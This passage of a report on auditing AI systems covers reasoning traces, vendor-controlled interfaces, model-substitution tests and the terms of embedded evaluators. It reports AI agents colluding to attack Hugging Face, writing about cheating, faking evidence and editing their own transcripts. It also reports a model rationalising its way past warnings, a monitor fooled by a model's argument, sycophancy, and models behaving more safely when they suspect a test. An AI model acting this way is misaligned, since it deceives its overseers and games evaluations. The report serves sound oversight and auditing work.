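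However, when the output included an explicit statement that the model was connected to a live system on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, but did not find that it was knowingly lying.

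Asking the model for its reasons was not much better than reading the trace. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% when told that the operators wouldn't see its reply. Tools for reading its activations gave only weak evidence that it was less sure than it claimed, and the lie detectors in Goyal's experiments also performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Anthropic says it still trusts traces and follow-up answers more than the other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is understandable, but the edited reruns provided better evidence in this case.

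The company also tested whether a new automated monitor that reads traces would have caught the incidents. The monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

### Six days at OpenAI

The largest outside audit of traces so far covers another attack from July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

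METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three investigators from outside OpenAI, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training.

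The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators were concerned about gaps in the material, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end, they had about 1,300 with raw traces, most of them from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This is a good method for auditors who receive records chosen by the vendor, because it checks them against a second source.

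The traces showed, more clearly than the messages and action logs could have, that the agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. No such scorer existed, but the belief explains why they went to so much trouble. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues to how the scoring worked, and many wrote openly about cheating and faking evidence. This supports Korbak and colleagues, since the work was long and difficult and the traces revealed much of what the agents were doing.

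METR also found that whenever agents wrote about tampering with their records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. This finding deserves more caution because it depends on what the agents did not write. Given Anthropic's experience, the lack of suspicious motives in the traces is only weak evidence that the agents had none.

There was too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was two million, the transcripts contained about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need around 65 years of full-time work to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI for this and took no other payment.

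The AI readers made mistakes that took some time to discover. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their reports could make a deceptive act sound harmless. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

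An auditor in this position can have people read a random sample of the traces that the AI reader labeled harmless. If they read 100 and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to about 3% of such traces may still contain something harmful, or 36 out of 1,200. An AI reader built on a different company's model would also be less likely to share the agents' blind spots, but it would have to run somewhere the vendor allows.

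OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Citing intellectual property, it limited that version to thirty raw trace excerpts, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased the others and says the company removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals, which matters most where the investigators weren't sure what a passage meant.

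The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, changing the record of their actions but not their reasoning. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. So an auditor can't treat a transcript as a neutral record if the agent could have changed it, and should compare it with logs kept on systems the agent can't reach.

### What to check a trace against

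A reasoning trace is better evidence of what a model wrote than of why it acted. The hospital assistant's trace, for example, might support some claims and not others.

| Claim about the assistant | What the raw trace is worth | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote about the interaction before approving the drug | Strong evidence, if the trace is complete | The vendor's log of that answer |
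| It calculated the dose from the patient's kidney function | Good evidence if editing the figure changes the dose | Reruns with a different figure |
| It relied on the antibiotic guideline | A lead to follow | The retrieval log, and reruns without the guideline |
| It looked up the patient's latest blood test | Weak evidence | The access log of the hospital's own records system |
| The doctor's seniority did not affect the answer | Almost none, if the trace is merely silent | Reruns in which a junior doctor asks |
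| It thought the patient was fictional | Weak evidence | Reruns with clearer signs that the patient is real |

Auditors should rerun the question several times under each condition, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the assistant approves clarithromycin in 14 of 20 runs when a consultant asks and in 5 of 20 when a junior doctor asks, seniority almost certainly affects the answer, even if it appears in none of the traces. If the counts were 11 and 9, the difference could easily be due to chance.

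To test whether a line in a reasoning trace affected what a model did, an auditor can change the line and rerun the model, but only if the vendor has kept that exact version and lets the auditor run it. METR couldn't do this with the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could read what those agents had written, but they couldn't check whether the agents would still have attacked if a line had been different.

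## What goes wrong when the vendor controls the interface?

Even when a system is still running, an auditor who tests it over the internet sees only what the vendor's computers send back. The answers may come from a setup that differs from the one customers use, or that the vendor replaces the next day. Most known cases look like ordinary technical or commercial decisions rather than dishonesty.

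### The tested version and the product

Most researchers test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions and collect the answers. But ordinary users type into a website or an app, where the company adds instructions, filters, search tools and memory of earlier conversations.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine standard tests. They asked each question five times through the API and five times through the chatbot interface. On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 4.6 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the same tests.

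Every system scored higher overall through the API, but some individual tests showed much larger differences, including some in favor of the website. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API. The order of the systems changed too. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but narrowly lost to it on the website.

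The researchers then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. They added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts, which made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the website. But the average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning effort didn't close it either. Wang and colleagues can't say what causes the gap, and they can't rule out that some companies serve slightly different models under matching names. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search, so the products people normally use may differ from the API even more.

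How much the difference between a vendor's API and its chat product matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to two GPT models, three times through the API and three times in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.3, 71% of answers through the API invited the patient to continue the conversation, compared with 98% in ChatGPT. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 99% through the API and 67% in ChatGPT, so an auditor can't measure the difference once and correct for it afterwards.

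The medical content differed much less. When GPT-5.3 answered the same question twice, the two answers shared about 65% of the medical concepts they introduced if they came by the same route, and about 62% if they came by different routes. An auditor who wants to know which diagnoses the model mentions could probably use the API. But the API is a poor guide to the sources ChatGPT cites, because answers by different routes shared only 11% of their web pages, compared with 17% to 18% for answers by the same route.

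Some features can't be tested through the API, such as ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that can draw on a user's medical records. When Pu and colleagues selected it by hand for all 50 questions, it activated for only 42, and the other eight were about somebody else's health.

Vendors sometimes describe such differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have the same parameters and differ only in their safeguards, and it specifies which one each test used. It also reports that the safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An auditor who tested only the API would therefore have underestimated the website's safety.

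An undisclosed safeguard would be a bigger problem. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests without telling the user, to avoid helping others develop advanced models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism, and that users now see when a weaker model takes over. Under the original plan, an AI researcher who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model was incapable or Anthropic had altered the request.

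### One name, several systems

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version under the same name (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

| April 2025 | What ChatGPT users got as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Until the 24th | The old version |
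| 24th to 25th | The new version, in a gradual rollout |
| Late on the 27th | The new version with changed instructions |
| 28th to 29th | The old version again, in a gradual return |

An auditor who tested GPT-4o on the 23rd and published on the 26th would have described a system that ChatGPT users no longer had. An auditor who started on the 26th and took four days would have combined results from three different systems. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

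The update had passed OpenAI's own checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the test results and user feedback. It now thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Outsiders could have tested for sycophancy, but only once the new version was public.

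A company can change its product's behaviour without altering the model. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was changed this way several times in 2025. In February, users noticed that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee, Fortune (2025) reported. In May, somebody made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat. xAI then began publishing the system prompts. By July, they included an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

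The February case is a good argument for publishing instructions, because users found the problem by reading them. But someone who read only the current system prompt could easily have missed the cause of another fault that July, when an update to other software brought back some old instructions and Grok posted extremist messages on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. The model's parameters wouldn't have revealed the cause either, since xAI said in the apology quoted by Wccftech that the fault was independent of the underlying model.

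These changes became known because millions of people were using the products and some of the products behaved outrageously. A hospital assistant that starts leaving out one drug warning in fifty would attract much less attention. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that companies update their models many times a year and often don't announce it.

### Is it the model on the label?

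Many companies rent out models that somebody else developed. They can save money by compressing a model (storing its parameters less precisely) or by sending some questions to a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to detect this from the answers alone, using a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers from the rented service and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

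Suppose the hospital has its own copy of the open model that its vendor claims to use. A pharmacist asks both the copy and the vendor's system, three times each, how to take a certain tablet.

| Hospital's copy | Vendor's service |
|---|---|
| take with food | take after food |
| take with food | take after food |
| take with water | take after meals |

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions in which they have the same word. "Take with food" and "take after food" match in two positions. The test combines the average similarities into a distance:

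distance = (average within the first set) + (average within the second set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

Within each set, the three pairs have 3, 2 and 2 matches, an average of 2.33. Between the sets, the nine pairs have 13 matches in total, an average of 1.44. The distance is the sum of the two within-set averages minus twice the between-set average, which is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2.89, or about 1.78. If both sets came from the same model, the averages within and between them would be about the same, and the distance would be close to zero.

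To check whether 1.78 could be due to chance, the pharmacist divides the six answers into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. The original division and the same division with the groups swapped give 1.78, and all the others give 0.11 or less. So even if the two models were the same, a result this extreme would occur two times in 20, which is too often to justify an accusation. With ten answers in each set, there are 184,756 possible divisions, enough to tell a real difference from chance.

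For each test, Gao and colleagues usually asked 25 questions and collected about ten answers to each. In simulations, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time. They then checked 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave statistically different answers from the model Meta had published. They had set the test so that an honest service would fail at most 1% of the time, which means fewer than one false alarm should be expected among the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the team published its code so others could repeat the work.

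Compression, watermarking and a mistake in the settings can all change a model's answers, so a failed test doesn't show that a service is worse or that anyone cheated. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside OpenAI has for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor of a closed model can still compare this month's answers with last month's. That would reveal an unannounced update, but not whether the vendor was serving the advertised model in the first place.

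A dishonest vendor can make it much harder to detect that it has substituted a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting compressed models and services that use a cheaper model for only some requests. A vendor could also recognise well-known test questions and send just those to the real model. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much, because it can rarely identify its exact version and the vendor can instruct it to give a different name. Word probabilities are better evidence where vendors provide them. The paper suggests secure hardware as a longer-term remedy.

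Honest companies also complicate the test because they choose different settings for randomness and repetition, which change the answers even when the model is the right one. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, evaluates a version of Gao's test adapted to allow for all these settings. It never detected the substitution when about 20 of 200 requests went to a substitute model.

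The company's own method calculates how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. Unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still look improbable. On 26 services believed to be honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 setups tested. But in one setup, where the substitute was an older model of the same size, it never caught the substitution, even with 400 requests.

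The right test depends on the purpose. An auditor who suspects fraud should allow for legitimate settings, as TokenRhythm does. A hospital that wants to know whether the published test scores apply to its assistant might prefer Gao's stricter comparison, because a legitimately compressed model can still get more doses wrong.

### When the model recognises a test

Even when a vendor serves the right model, a test may mislead because models can often tell that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) examined this in models that control simulated robots. Given hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases where its reasoning trace suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of cases where the trace contained no such suspicion.

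These figures show a correlation, and suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the most obviously dangerous. The effect on the overall result depends on how often the model is suspicious. If suspicion caused the entire gap, the auditor would measure 36% instead of 39% if the model suspected a test in a fifth of cases, and 24% if it always did. Suspicion doesn't reliably make a model careful. In one pouring task, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, decided that it was expected to pour, and did so.

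Experiments that change what a model is told provide better evidence of whether awareness of a test causes a change in behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a question was part of a test greatly reduced the bias being measured. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, since one study found that recognising a test raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and another found little effect on several open models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

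More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared ordinary tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of real use. In the simulations, three measures of test recognition were within 2.6 times their levels in real use, much closer than in the ordinary tests. Outsiders will find this hard to copy because the vendor has most of the real conversations that a good simulation depends on.

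### Rules about what auditors may ask

Vendors also set the terms of use. Wang and colleagues wrote software to operate the chatbot websites, and they warn that companies' terms may forbid this even for research. To avoid overloading the sites, they asked at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the 7,290 questions they needed for one system take six days of running nonstop, and the vendor may update the system in the meantime.

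Tests of dangerous behaviour carry a greater risk. To find out whether the hospital assistant helps people harm themselves, an auditor might have to ask about overdoses in 200 different ways, which looks like misuse. The vendor may close the account, and an auditor who expects this may avoid the subject.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). An article about the proposal, also titled *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, explains that several companies at the time already protected people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as ways to break into an account, but generally not people who tested for bias or dangerous advice. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to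 decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Companies have been slow to adopt the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven leading developers it covered offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since written a safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and commissions their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year.

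A company that adopts HackerOne's text can authorise research only on its own systems, which limits the protection for auditors of products built on another company's model. If the hospital assistant's vendor adopted the text, an auditor would be protected from the vendor, but the model's supplier could still object to the 200 questions about overdoses.

### Data from the company under study

Social media researchers have relied on data from the companies they study for longer than AI auditors have. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. The missing users had not engaged with political pages enough for the company to estimate their politics, so researchers using the data to study political behaviour had seen only the more political half of those users. Facebook called this a technical error. Fabio Giglietto,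 an Italian researcher, had noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published.

Academics had much better terms in a later study of the 2020 American election, on which they worked with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. One of the resulting papers, by Guess and colleagues in *Science* in 2023, compared Facebook's usual news feed, in which an algorithm chooses the posts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

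Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the "usual" feed in the experiment was not the one people normally saw. Around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the experiment, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Suppose 10% of the news in the normal feed is untrustworthy, compared with 8% in the newest-first feed, and the emergency changes cut the 10% to 6%. A study during the emergency would find that the algorithm reduces people's exposure to misinformation, even though it increases their exposure for most of the year.

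Those percentages are invented, and the critics did not prove that the result would have reversed. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and the original authors stood by their findings. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. An editorial in *Science* nevertheless accepted that the emergency measures might have influenced the conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Freedom to publish didn't help the academics, because they lacked a stable system to study.

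### Keeping track of the system

A vendor can give auditors a version that stays fixed for the whole audit, and some APIs already allow this. In Wang's study, the name used for GPT-5.4 included a date, while GPT-5.3's ended in "latest", which lets the vendor change the model behind it. A dated model isn't enough for the hospital assistant, because the vendor can still change the instructions, filters or documents. A fixed version should include all of them, and the vendor should keep it long enough for someone to check the findings.

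A change log should cover the same parts. For GPT-4o in April 2025, it would have recorded the change of instructions on the 27th as well as the two model changes. For Facebook in 2020, it would have listed the 63 emergency measures with their dates.

Auditors also need some evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation. They can buy ordinary accounts, without saying who they are, and put a sample of their questions through the product customers use. For example, an auditor who sends 2,000 questions through the API might also enter 200 of them on the hospital's own screens. The auditor should ask each question several times by each route. A large difference between the two sets of answers would mean the API results don't describe the product.

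Repeating a test can reveal changes that the vendor didn't announce. Suppose a pharmacist asks the assistant the same 100 questions every Monday. One week it gets 90 right and the next week 80, with 12 answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, or about once every 18 months in a weekly test. The pharmacist should therefore ask the 14 questions again, along with some new ones, before accusing the vendor of an unannounced update.

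## What access do outside auditors get today, and on what terms?

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by working inside the company, with its records and staff. In 2026 the largest AI developers began to let a few outside groups do this. These assessors, known as embedded evaluators, have seen evidence that no customer could get. But the companies chose them, decided where they could look, and could usually remove material from what the evaluators published.

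Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. A model can do harm inside the company while still in development, and the risk depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. Testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before that version existed.

The arrangements so far cover general-purpose models and focus mostly on the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes. An auditor of the hospital assistant would have to settle the same terms with the vendor.

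### Four companies in one month

In the broadest arrangement, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covers rogue deployment, in which agents operate inside a company beyond its control. The companies gave METR raw reasoning traces and other internal information. METR needed their approval to publish non-public evidence, but the companies had no say over its conclusions.

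This division lets a company withhold the evidence behind a conclusion that METR publishes. Suppose METR concludes that a company's monitoring is poor because of three incidents, and the company won't release them. The conclusion will look like an opinion, and it will look unfair if the company does release the evidence in its favour. METR therefore opens the report with a redaction statement, which says that no company held back anything important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers then know when important evidence is missing, though they still can't check how well METR weighed the evidence.

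### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

Anthropic also publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared the draft with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what Anthropic had removed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and also drew on its own tests of the model, so it relied less on Anthropic's evidence.

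In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. If a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could do their job and all 20 say no, up to about 14% of all its researchers could still think the answer is yes.

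Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted a missing response as a no. In the invented example, that mistake would lower the upper limit only from 15% to 14%. But a reader with only the summary could not have found the mistake, and might reasonably wonder whether there were larger ones.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. By May, however, the model had been in public use for months. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in the key fields, and nobody had reported it doing so. This is good evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

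Anthropic revised the report and METR reviewed the revision too, but METR told readers to rely on its review of the original. This rule is sensible because if a company could correct its report before anyone read the criticism, the published review would make the company's first attempt look better than it was.

### The October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers don't want. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training.

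The difference matters because the reviewers' reason is that the models lack ability, and that protection shrinks with each more capable model, which the company is working hard to build. If good training had made the models safe, better training might keep the next ones safe.

The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, such a report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 16%.

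Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. The reviewers read them in the internal version and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This shows why reviewers need the unredacted text. Anthropic may still have had good reasons to withhold each example, and one case can't show that redactions usually make a company look better.

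The terms of this review were poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, with no access to the systems or staff behind it, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could cut any part of the review or block its publication, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

### More access, less evidence in print

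METR also had a team inside Anthropic that autumn to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

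They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much less reassuring than the one in the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR was allowed to list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

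Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. This is more plausible here than it would be for most audits, because a full account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would also show competitors how to speed up theirs. But readers can't assess the hidden evidence themselves, and METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

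METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company judging whether it has reached a threshold it set itself has an obvious reason to say no, so a second judgment is valuable even if outsiders can see little of its basis.

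The contract for the October review had harsher terms than the one for the November assessment, and it let Anthropic veto the review. Yet Anthropic left the October review intact and cut a great deal from the November assessment. The October reviewers had seen less, so they had less confidential information to reveal. A buyer comparing audit reports should therefore look at what the company removed as well as what it had the right to remove.

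### The September pledges

After the Hugging Face attack, the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised outside auditors much more access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI too.

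The two companies also promised freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people who knew about the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one company would carry its secrets to another.

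*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by the 8th Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, and that it keeps a right to approve reports only from new firms, while they learn how its models work. The October review doesn't fit this description well, since Anthropic could have vetoed it even though it had been working with METR for a year. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

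Reuters also reports two ideas for preventing leaks. One was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for an employee to tell them anything in confidence. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction might protect secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and it would make a comparison like METR's four-company report much harder to staff.

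On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. As described, this is the best access any outside group has reported. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

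### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's version came a month later and was much narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four groups on 16 November, along with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reasonably says that this looks a lot like contract work.

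Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they want to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable.

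Apollo's use of conversations is more restricted. It may publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo can confirm this from logs, it can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. Some rule like this is fair, because employees can be mistaken and don't speak for the company. But it also restricts evidence about unrecorded events, which an auditor can get only by talking to people.

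Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

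OpenAI must approve each staff member. It can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce says this isn't employee-level access, and it hopes for a deeper assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can appear in models the public never sees. If Transluce finds such behaviour in an internal-only model, only OpenAI and the committee would learn about it under these terms.

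### The argument over scope

Critics objected within days. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find out what they are missing, which is hard to do from a list of documents someone else picked.

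OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the groups were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is compatible with what Von Arx said, because evaluators can have deep access to one area and no access to most others.

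In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI says the pilot provides models, training records, monitoring information, computing power and help from staff.

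Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI lists the kinds of material and Apollo objects to how much of the company's work the material covers. Coverage matters because finding no subversion in one part of one model's training would be almost no evidence about the rest. Apollo may therefore report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, and its agreement at least lets it explain why.

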